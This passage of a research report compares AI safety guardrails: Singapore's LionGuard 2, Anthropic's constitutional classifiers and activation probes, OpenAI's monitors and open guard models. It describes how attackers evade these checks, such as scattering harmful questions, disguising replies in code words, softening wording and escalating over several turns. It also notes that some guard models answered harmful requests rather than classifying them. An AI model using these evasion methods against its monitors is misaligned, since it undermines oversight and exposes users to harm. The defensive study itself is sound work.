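| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 77.1 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 77.5 |

LionGuard 2 is far ahead on Singlish, but it scores below its predecessor on Tamil and below three of the other systems on this English collection. Thian reports scores of 88% for Chinese and 78% for Malay in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, but Tan and colleagues' tables are inconsistent about which of these two scores belongs to which language.

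RabakBench may slightly overstate the Singlish advantage, because several of the same researchers created it and it uses GovTech's definitions of harm, which the other companies did not design their systems around. But local data made a large difference. When Tan and colleagues trained the network only on public English collections, its average F1 was 45.3%. It was 80.3% with only Singaporean comments and 81.5% with both.

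Tamil speakers currently get worse protection than Singlish speakers from the same government service, and machine translation did not make up for the lack of local data. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9% on Tamil, and adding Malay and Tamil translations of the same comments lowered the score to 23.1%. The researchers suspect that many comments lost their offensive meaning in translation.

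The researchers also added random misspellings, punctuation and capitalisation changes to the Singlish texts. LionGuard 2's score fell by only 1.5 percentage points, while OpenAI's fell by nearly 12. This suggests that LionGuard 2 copes well with careless typing. The test is weaker evidence about deliberate evasion, because an attacker would try different spellings until one worked. GovTech has since released LionGuard 2.1.

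### An off-topic detector trained before launch

Before a chatbot launches, an agency has no user questions on which to train a classifier. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) solved this problem by using GPT-4o to generate questions. The model wrote system prompts for many imaginary chatbots and, for each one, both on-topic and off-topic questions. For a healthcare policy chatbot, an on-topic question might be about subsidies, and an off-topic one might be a request to write a computer program. This produced more than two million pairs of system prompt and question.

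The researchers used some of these pairs to train two small classifiers. A bi-encoder converts the system prompt and the question into numbers separately and compares them. A cross-encoder processes the two together, which can reveal subtler connections. Both take the system prompt as input, so an agency can use them for a new chatbot without retraining. The researchers then tested several methods on 17,201 invented pairs not used in training.

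| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the question | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, told in its system prompt to refuse | 94% | 97% |
| Similarity score with no training | 97% | 42% |

The small classifiers did about as well as far larger models and took about 0.03 seconds per question on a modest graphics processor. But GPT-4o wrote both the training questions and the test questions, and real people's questions are likely to be vaguer and less predictable. On questions written by a different model, Llama 3.1, the cross-encoder's recall was 94% and the bi-encoder's was 90%. Chua and colleagues accept that synthetic data may be biased, and recommend retraining on real questions after launch.

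They also tested whether an off-topic detector could stop attacks, by pairing each harmful request from existing collections with a random system prompt. The bi-encoder flagged 99% of the requests in one collection, HarmBench, and 86% in a Singaporean one. On JailbreakBench, which also contains harmless requests, its precision was 84% and its recall 82%. The cross-encoder, which had been slightly better on the invented questions, had only 76% precision and 68% recall.

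The JailbreakBench precision is hard to interpret. A good detector for a healthcare chatbot should flag a harmless question about cooking as off topic, but a test for jailbreaks alone would count that as a mistake. The high recall on harmful requests also comes from an easy test, because most of the requests had nothing to do with the chatbot's subject and the detector could reject them without recognising any harm. That would not work for a harmful request that is on topic, such as asking a benefits chatbot how to make a false claim.

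GovTech has used the detector internally since September 2024. According to Chua and colleagues, agencies typically set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 after trying it on their own users.

### How the two designs compare

GOV.UK Chat's method is more flexible. If GDS wants to forbid a new kind of answer, it can add a sentence to its list of rules and test the result the same day, whereas GovTech would usually need examples to train a new classifier. GovTech's off-topic detector is a partial exception, since an agency can change what the detector allows by rewriting the system prompt. A language model can also apply rules that depend on judging, for example, whether an answer explains a benefit or advises someone to claim it.

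Sentinel's small classifiers are faster and easier to adjust. An agency that gets too many complaints can raise a threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 and measure the effect, without rewriting any instructions. Sharing the service also means agencies don't each have to build their own guardrails, and an improvement to one detector helps every application that uses it. But wording that gets past the detector in one chatbot may also work in others, though different thresholds would limit this.

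The two governments also differ in what they publish. GDS releases its code but withholds its prompts. GovTech has released LionGuard 2 and its off-topic detectors in full, so outsiders can test them. Attackers can also practise on them in private, as they could with GDS's prompts if GDS published them. GovTech withholds most of LionGuard's training data for privacy and copyright reasons.

GDS has published a count of real attacks but no precision, recall or false positive rate for its guardrails. GovTech has published precision and recall for its off-topic detector and F1 scores for LionGuard 2, but no comparable count of attacks on live services. These figures don't show which design stops more attacks or inconveniences fewer people.

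Singapore is now testing a chatbot much like Britain's, which may make a closer comparison possible. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reported the trial in August. SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* describes a service that explains government schemes and directs people to official websites, but does not mention whether Sentinel screens users' questions. Neither chatbot can submit an application or decide whether someone is eligible for help, so a successful jailbreak could produce a bad answer but not a false benefits claim. That may change in Britain, where GDS is exploring ways for AI to complete tasks for users.

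## Trained classifiers on commercial chatbots

Anthropic and OpenAI run general chatbots that answer questions on almost any subject, so they can't reject off-topic requests as a government service can. A chemistry student and a poisoner may ask about the same compound. But unlike most government agencies, the two companies can train classifiers on very large sets of examples, and because they run the models themselves, they can check the numbers inside a model as well as the text going in and out.

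Anthropic has described its Constitutional Classifiers in unusual detail. They target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a council that builds a chatbot on one of Anthropic's Claude models would need other checks for other kinds of misuse.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

The method starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what is allowed and what is not. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a list about chemical weapons allows, for example, explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

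The researchers then use language models to turn the list into training data. A model with no safety training writes and answers questions in every category, allowed and forbidden, and another model removes any refusals. Software then makes variants by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content however someone words it. The researchers also add harmless questions written by contractors, to show the classifier what ordinary requests look like.

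They used this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's question. The output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and updates this estimate at every token (a word or part of a word). If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software stops the reply.

Scoring each token lets users read an answer as the model writes it, which GOV.UK Chat's output check does not yet allow.

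### What the first version achieved and cost

The earliest prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which was too much for any company to run as a service. The researchers greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of variant. They also built the new classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to reduce the cost.

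They tested this improved version with rules about chemical weapons only, using thousands of software-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute than running it alone, and the refusal rate on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues measured that increase on 5,000 conversations, where it equals 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant.

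The 86% reflects how dangerous the chosen attacks were, not how often Claude fails in ordinary use, because the researchers had discarded any attempt that didn't work on a model without safety training. In a random sample of prompts that human testers had written against the prototype, only about 14% succeeded against Claude with its ordinary training. An input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Many of these prompts were poor attacks, since even the model without safety training gave a successful answer to only about 16%.

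Both test sets were static. The generated set included attacks designed to get past classifiers, and 5,681 of the attempts used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training variants. The 4.4% figure is therefore better evidence than a result on familiar attacks would be, but nobody revised the attempts after seeing which ones failed.

In 2024, GDS gave a general model written instructions instead of fine-tuning one, which left open whether fine-tuning would work better. Sharma and colleagues' experiment also compared their fine-tuned classifiers with three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that were given only instructions, or instructions and examples. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less than all three. The result may not hold for a long list of rules on tone, politics and personal data.

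### Checking the reply together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in further tests of this design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through a longer, innocent text, and the input classifier failed to detect it. Others got the model to disguise its reply, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. The output classifier received only the reply, so it could not determine what those words stood for.

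Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive worse instructions. Cunningham and colleagues don't rely on this effect, because the large difference between the two attacks' scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

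Their solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the question. It first checks the question alone, then rechecks the exchange after each batch of tokens the model adds. If the question sets up a code, the classifier has the key when it scores the reply. The scattered question is also easier to detect, because the model often has to put the pieces together at the start of its answer.

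The researchers found that their input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so they didn't have to train a new kind of classifier. But the input classifier was larger than the old output classifier, and running it on every reply increased the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. The main classifier checks only the exchanges that the smaller one flags, and the user notices nothing unless the main classifier flags the exchange too.

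Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything, it can have a high false positive rate. The researchers could therefore set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the main one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If running the main classifier on everything costs 1, the two stages together cost

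1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small first-stage classifier accounts for 77% of that, so replacing it with one that uses almost no compute would save far more than making the main classifier more efficient.

### A probe on the model's activations

While a language model writes, it calculates thousands of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are called activations, and the model normally discards them after use. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes them as its input. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

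z = w · a + b

p(harmful) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *a* is the list of activations from all the layers, *w* is the list of weights learned in training, and *b* is a constant. The raw score *z*, called a logit, is 0 when the probability is 50%, positive above that and negative below.

The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already calculated. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

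A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, perhaps because an innocent answer mentions a poison by name. In training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2. Alone, the high-scoring token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is about −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%. A reply that is harmful throughout would still have a high average. In use, the software keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

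The training data also created a problem because each exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe needs to produce a score at every token. Two replies might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, but only one goes on to describe making a weapon. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score the shared paragraph at about 50%, because half the examples containing it are labeled harmful. It would then raise false alarms on ordinary chemistry.

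To avoid this, the researchers gave each token a weight that depends on how harmful the probe currently rates it:

weight at token t = e^(z̄ₜ) / (sum of e^(z̄) over all tokens)

loss = sum of (weight × prediction error at that token)

This is called a softmax weighting. If three positions in a harmful reply have averages of −4, −4 and 2, the third gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, so long as it gives a high score once the dangerous part begins. In a harmless reply, any position with a high score also gets most of the weight, so training penalizes false alarms heavily. This suits a system that cuts off an answer after a single high score.

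Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work they had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, a better result than the small first-stage classifier's and almost as good as the main classifier's. The probe did worse without the averaging, without the weighting, or with fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the other classifiers did, which is a reason to have it escalate exchanges rather than refuse them.

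### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe replaces the small classifier as the first stage. If its score crosses a threshold, the software runs the main classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The final decision still uses the probe because it and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On the testers' exchanges, their scores matched less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than either alone. The researchers chose the best weights for these comparisons on the same data they used to report the results, which can make a system look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights did nearly as well.

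To see how the stages work, suppose a hospital pharmacist asks why two cleaning products are dangerous together, and the model begins to explain which gas they give off and how to treat someone who has inhaled it. Cunningham and colleagues do not publish their thresholds, so assume the software escalates any score above 0 and stops any reply with a final score above 1.

The probe gives the exchange a score of 1.2, equivalent to a 77% probability of harm, and the software escalates it. The main classifier, which has both the question and the reply, gives a score of −2.4, or 8%. The final score is

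0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × (−2.4) = 0.66 − 1.08 = −0.42

This is below 1, so the pharmacist gets the rest of her answer. If the main classifier had given a score of 2.0, the final score would have been 1.56 and the software would have stopped the reply.

The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms but not the attacks it misses. If the probe had given a dangerous exchange a score of −0.5, the main classifier would never have run.

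### A month of live traffic

Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

The share of traffic escalated also explains most of the saving in compute. The earlier cascade used about 43% of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. With a first stage that uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic escalated, that figure falls to about 5.5%, which is the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

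The comparison covers four systems. Compute figures are relative to the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers and is set to 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
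| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses by far the least compute, and testers found the fewest vulnerabilities per query in it, although that rate is based on a single discovery. It uses seven-eighths less compute than the two-stage cascade but would refuse about 140 more questions in every million, which is a small drawback for that saving. The probe's weakness on scientific questions may be one reason for the extra refusals. The comparison is not exact, though, because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times, and their users may have asked different things.

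The table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older design, about a fifth of the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the two figures are for different systems. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with new classifiers and broader rules on weapons, and set its thresholds so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Sharma and colleagues had allowed extra refusals on up to 0.5% of WildChat conversations with several turns and 5% of those with one.

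They also measured refusals differently. The 0.38% was an increase found in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.073% came from the first week of live traffic. At a rate of 0.073%, a sample of 5,000 would contain about four refusals, too few for a reliable estimate.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from the 0.073% in the researchers' own table, the drop is 32%. The researchers counted everything the system flagged, which may have included some real attacks, although Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The share of queries flagged by mistake is therefore at most 0.05%.

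A refusal rate averaged over all users doesn't show who gets refused. A toxicology student might regularly set off a weapons classifier that someone planning a holiday will probably never trigger. Sharma and colleagues found that the first version increased refusals more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

### OpenAI's topic-first monitor

OpenAI also uses two stages. In the company's description of its system for GPT-5, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checked only whether a text was related to biology. If it was, a slower and more capable model assessed whether the text was dangerous. Anthropic's first stage instead screens for signs of harm or a jailbreak, so an ordinary biology question should usually not reach the second stage.

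Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intentions. A question about a virus is still obviously about a virus when its wording seems innocent, so the first stage should pass it on. However, this also sends every biology student's homework to the more computationally demanding second stage. The method is also vulnerable to attackers who hide the topic by replacing every biological term with a code word.

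OpenAI extended this design for GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) released in mid-2026. It classed all three as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, the level at which it adds special safeguards. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the first stage now screens for cybersecurity content as well as biology, and a model trained to reason about safety makes the second check.

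NeuralTrust also describes a new classifier on the activations of Sol and Terra. If it detects that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to continue. The pause is a useful compromise for a service that shows answers as the model writes them, because an honest user waits briefly instead of losing the whole answer, and a dangerous reply stops before the user can read the worst of it.

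The two companies have therefore arrived at similar designs. Each has a check that uses little compute and runs on all traffic, a check that uses more compute and runs on a small part of it, and a classifier that uses the model's activations.

### Guard models that anyone can download

An operator that can't train its own classifier can download a guard model, a language model already trained to judge whether a text is safe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and came out on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA (2025). It accepts text and images, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a list of any categories the content violates. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a family of multilingual guard models that can judge both questions and replies.

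OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, instead takes a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language and reasons about whether the text breaks it. OpenAI based it on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool trained with rewards for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. An agency could use gpt-oss-safeguard much as GDS uses a general model.

This training improved performance modestly. On two collections of texts, the 120-billion-parameter version had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%, compared with 80.4% and 76.7% for the general model it came from. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform the model, and that the model can be slow and expensive to run.

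gpt-oss-safeguard is difficult to compare with other guard models because it has no policy of its own. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduced a rival guard model, tested gpt-oss-safeguard with a policy written by its own researchers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* used a different policy. Each test therefore measured a policy as well as a model, and an operator with a better policy might get better results.

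Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran its test in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guard models involved. It used 7,232 prompts from three public collections and gave each collection equal weight in the average. The smallest collection has 450 prompts, many of which contain alarming words but are harmless, and the largest has 5,083, so each mistake on the smallest counts about eleven times as much as one on the largest. Artificial Analysis doesn't name a single best guard model, and advises operators to decide first whether a missed attack or a false alarm would do more harm to their service.

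Another problem with public collections is that developers may have trained their guard models on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The gap for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 was only 6.5 percentage points.

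Young suggests that training on the public prompts may explain such gaps. But many of the new prompts also presented a harmful request as academic research or ordinary business, which would make them harder to recognise even for a guard model trained on neither set. The test can't separate the two explanations. Either way, operators can't count on a published accuracy figure to hold for unfamiliar attacks.

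Young also found that two of the guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. A guard model is still a language model and can write whatever a chatbot can. Operators should therefore have their software extract the verdict and never show users the guard model's text.

The balance between the two errors also changes from test to test. In Young's results, three versions of Llama Guard passed at least 97% of harmless prompts but caught no more than 22% of harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found the reverse for Llama Guard 2, which raised false alarms far more often than it missed attacks. These results don't contradict each other, since the versions and prompts differed, but they show why an operator needs to test a guard model on questions from its own users. *TRACE* also found that guard models remain vulnerable to requests written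 in code.

### Requests that the model would answer

A guardrail adds protection only when it blocks a harmful request that the chatbot would have answered, and most benchmarks don't separate these requests from the ones the chatbot would have refused anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote each of 647 harmful requests into three versions with the same aim, ranging from blunt to indirect. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, would answer 12 of the requests in the blunt version and 340 in the indirect version.

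Karne then set each guard model to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts and measured how many of the indirect requests it caught. The last column covers 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

| Check | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
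| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |

Every check did worse on the requests that mattered, those that Gemma would answer. Two automated graders agreed that Gemma had given a harmful answer to 86% of the 344 indirect requests, so these were not just milder requests that it was right to answer. The guard models and the chatbot seem to share the weakness of treating explicit wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne left the text of the indirect requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction associated with blunt wording. Among requests that Gemma would answer, the share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%.

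Combining checks helped little. The best pair reduced the number missed from 153 to 108 but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. On its own, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to allow the same number of false alarms.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than checks on text, because an attacker has less control over a model's activations than over its words. But in Karne's test, softer wording changed the activations too, and the probe caught a smaller share of the answered requests than three of the four guard models did. Karne's probe, however, used only the request and learned from 3,000 general examples. Anthropic's probe also scores the reply, where the harmful content eventually has to appear, and learned from a much larger set about weapons. It may therefore avoid much of this weakness, though Cunningham and colleagues did not run Karne's test.

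More varied training data can reduce the problem. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each written at all three levels of directness. Among held-out requests that Gemma would answer, it then caught 89%, up from 24%. Training it instead on harmless requests that sound dangerous, a common way to reduce false alarms, taught it to overlook indirect wording.

### Readable rules over activations

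A probe gives a score but no reason for it. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, combine activations with the kind of written rule that staff can inspect. They train a small detector to recognise 23 elements in a model's activations, such as making a threat, discussing tax or telling someone to click on something. An operator then writes rules that combine them. The rule for phishing, for example, is

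refuse if the model is creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to grant access OR dealing with personal information)

When the rule blocks a reply, staff can see which elements the detector found and at which words. They can also change the rule without retraining the detector.

The researchers tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including tax scams and racist content, with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed. GAVEL scored 96% and Llama Guard 4 scored 93%. An ordinary classifier trained on the activations for each kind of misuse scored 92% and flagged 7% of harmless conversations, while GAVEL flagged fewer than 1%. The rules added less than 1% to the time the model took to write each token. Trained only on English examples, GAVEL still caught at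 least 86% of the misuse in Spanish and Mandarin.

The test favoured GAVEL in some ways. The researchers wrote its rules for exactly these nine kinds of misuse, while Llama Guard 4 has general categories. The same language model also generated both the training examples and the test conversations. GAVEL did much worse on some conversations from other sources, flagging 8.8% of those in UltraChat, a general collection. A public service with that rate would interrupt about one in 11 harmless conversations.

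Readable rules at least make such mistakes easier to anticipate. GAVEL's rule against election propaganda applies whenever the model creates content about electoral politics. A civil servant who read the rule could see that it might block a leaflet on how to register to vote, and could narrow the rule before launch.

GAVEL and Anthropic's probe both need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell commercial models don't normally provide. An agency that rents such a model has to rely on whatever probes the developer runs, and can add only checks on the text. It could run its own activation rules on an open model, but it would have to operate the model itself.

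## Fixed test sets compared with attackers who adapt

A fixed test set takes few resources to use, anyone can repeat the test, and researchers can compare two filters on the same prompts. The score measures how well a filter recognises attacks like those in the set, but an attacker who sees which attempts fail will stop sending similar ones.

### What a score on a fixed test set measures

A detector can score well on a fixed test set without having learned much about attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of several open models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Researchers usually hold out some prompts from every collection for testing and train on the rest. On this kind of test, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random malicious prompt a higher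 score than a random harmless one.

Fomin then left out one whole collection at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the missing one. In this stricter test, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the probe put 88 in 1,000 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, compared with about 4 in 1,000 in the usual test.

The probe had partly learned to recognise the collections. Six of them contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A detector that recognises the layout of an office email can label it harmless regardless of what it asks for. A separate classifier correctly identified the collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Collections that mix attacks with harmless prompts had the same problem. On one that is half malicious, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower when Fomin left the whole collection out of training.

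To find these shortcuts, Fomin used a second network that breaks activations into features people can interpret more easily, and calculated for each feature

retention = lowest value of (weight without one collection / weight with all collections)

When a collection is left out, a feature that helps to recognise attacks everywhere has a retention near 1. The retention of a shortcut, a feature that works only because of that collection, drops towards 0 or changes sign. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not close the gap.

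Even the stricter test was static, so the 0.912 shows how the probe copes with unfamiliar attacks but not with adaptive ones.

### How the attacks have changed

Early jailbreaks were mostly prompts that people copied from one another. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that users could once simply tell a model to ignore its safety instructions. A fixed test set suits such attacks because people reuse the same text.

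As developers blocked the common wordings, attackers began to disguise their requests, for example with elaborate role-play or by putting them in a form that the chatbot could interpret but a smaller filter could not. Others spread a request over several conversational turns, each of which looked harmless alone. Attackers have also automated the work. A program can have one language model write an attempt, show it the chatbot's reply and prompt it to try again.

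Malicious requests spread over several turns are especially hard to catch with a filter that checks one message at a time. Hassan and colleagues tested BAGEL, their group of small classifiers, and several other detectors on 2,400 conversations, roughly half of them malicious. They either joined all the turns into one text or checked each turn separately and flagged the conversation if any turn looked malicious.

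| Detector | Text checked | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five classifiers | Whole conversation | 10.6% | 74.8% |
| BAGEL, five classifiers | Each turn | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Whole conversation | 88.6% | 6.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Each turn | 70.9% | 23.9% |
| ToxicDetector | Whole conversation | 48.6% | 6.7% |

None of these would be good enough for a public service. Checking each turn caught more attacks, but it also gives a filter more chances to flag a harmless conversation. If a filter flags 10% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 57% of harmless conversations with eight turns. Checking the whole conversation at once avoids this, but BAGEL's classifiers accept only 512 tokens, so Hassan and colleagues had to truncate long conversations. They had also trained BAGEL only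 on single messages, so training on conversations might improve its results.

A defence that works against repeated single messages may still fail against a conversation. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares several ways of making a model itself more resistant to attack. Protective system prompts, and a method that pushes the model's activations towards refusal, did reasonably well against attackers who sent many versions of one message, but badly against those who escalated over several turns. Two kinds of adapter, which adjust the model's weights or activations, improved the defence against these escalating conversations by about 15 and 30 percentage points.

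### What more rounds reveal

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from trying again. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a language model has a task and an attacker controls some of the text the model reads. In one, a coding assistant's context includes a previous user's password, and the attacker wins if the password appears in a reply.

The attacker is also a language model. It sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and whether each attempt counted as a success. The defender starts every round with no memory of the last. A battle ends at the first success or after 15 rounds. Three models played both roles, with five battles for each combination and 945 battles in total.

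| Defender | Battles lost in the first round | Battles lost within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have given two of the three models a perfect score. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so more rounds would probably have raised it further. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range of success rates for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

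Some of this increase could have come from luck, since attackers had 15 attempts. To test this, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts without letting them see what had happened before. On three scenarios, these attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36 (36%). Winning none of 36 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, which is still far below 36%. Most of the advantage on these scenarios therefore came from learning.

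Memory also helped the defender. In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against a defender that forgot each round and 17 of 54 against one that remembered the conversation. They won 8 of 54 when the defender with memory also had instructions written for a continuing conversation. But an attacker can remove this advantage by opening a new conversation, unless the operator links conversations to an account.

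Jain and colleagues also recorded the messages from 62 successful battles and sent them again, unchanged. The messages succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had originally worked on and 12% against the other two. Transfer between models was very uneven. Messages that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Many fixed test sets are similar collections of attacks developed against a different system, so a chatbot that blocks nearly all of them may still be vulnerable to attacks aimed at its own weaknesses.

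The models had different weaknesses. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, Opus revealed the password in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3. When the attacker forged a reviewer's score to get a research paper accepted, the forgery succeeded in 26 of 60 battles against Gemini and in none against Opus. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. This cut successful forgeries from 13 in 45 battles to none, but the password still leaked in 18 of 45. An operator whose chatbot holds private data should therefore give much more weight to the password scenario than to the average.

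The ranking also depends on what counts as a loss. Under a broader rule that counts forbidden text anywhere in the reply, Opus lost 15.2% of its battles and GPT-5.4 lost 10.8%, which reverses their order. Some of the extra losses were only refusals that repeated text the attacker had supplied.

### A game that counts harm to ordinary users

People can try strategies that an attacking model would not think of or would refuse to carry out. The AI security company Lakera runs an online game called Gandalf, in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Defences vary by level, and players advance by entering the right password, so the game records successes without needing a judge. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that assigned models and defences at random. In just over five weeks in autumn 2024, 15,448 players sent it 279,675 prompts.

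The researchers wanted a measure that would not reward a defence for blocking everybody. They score attackers and ordinary users separately and combine the results:

value = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness

Security is the share of attackers who never succeed, however many times they try. Usefulness is the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The operator sets λ between 0 and 1 according to how much users' convenience matters.

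Suppose filter A stops 90% of attackers and leaves 80% of ordinary sessions uninterrupted, while filter B stops 80% of attackers and leaves 98% of ordinary sessions uninterrupted. With λ at 0.5, B scores higher, 0.89 to 0.85. With λ at 0.1, which might suit a chatbot that holds medical records, A scores higher, 0.89 to 0.82. The operator still has to choose λ, but the formula makes that choice explicit.

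Counting false alarms by session is also more realistic. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of questions will interrupt nearly 10% of ten-question sessions.

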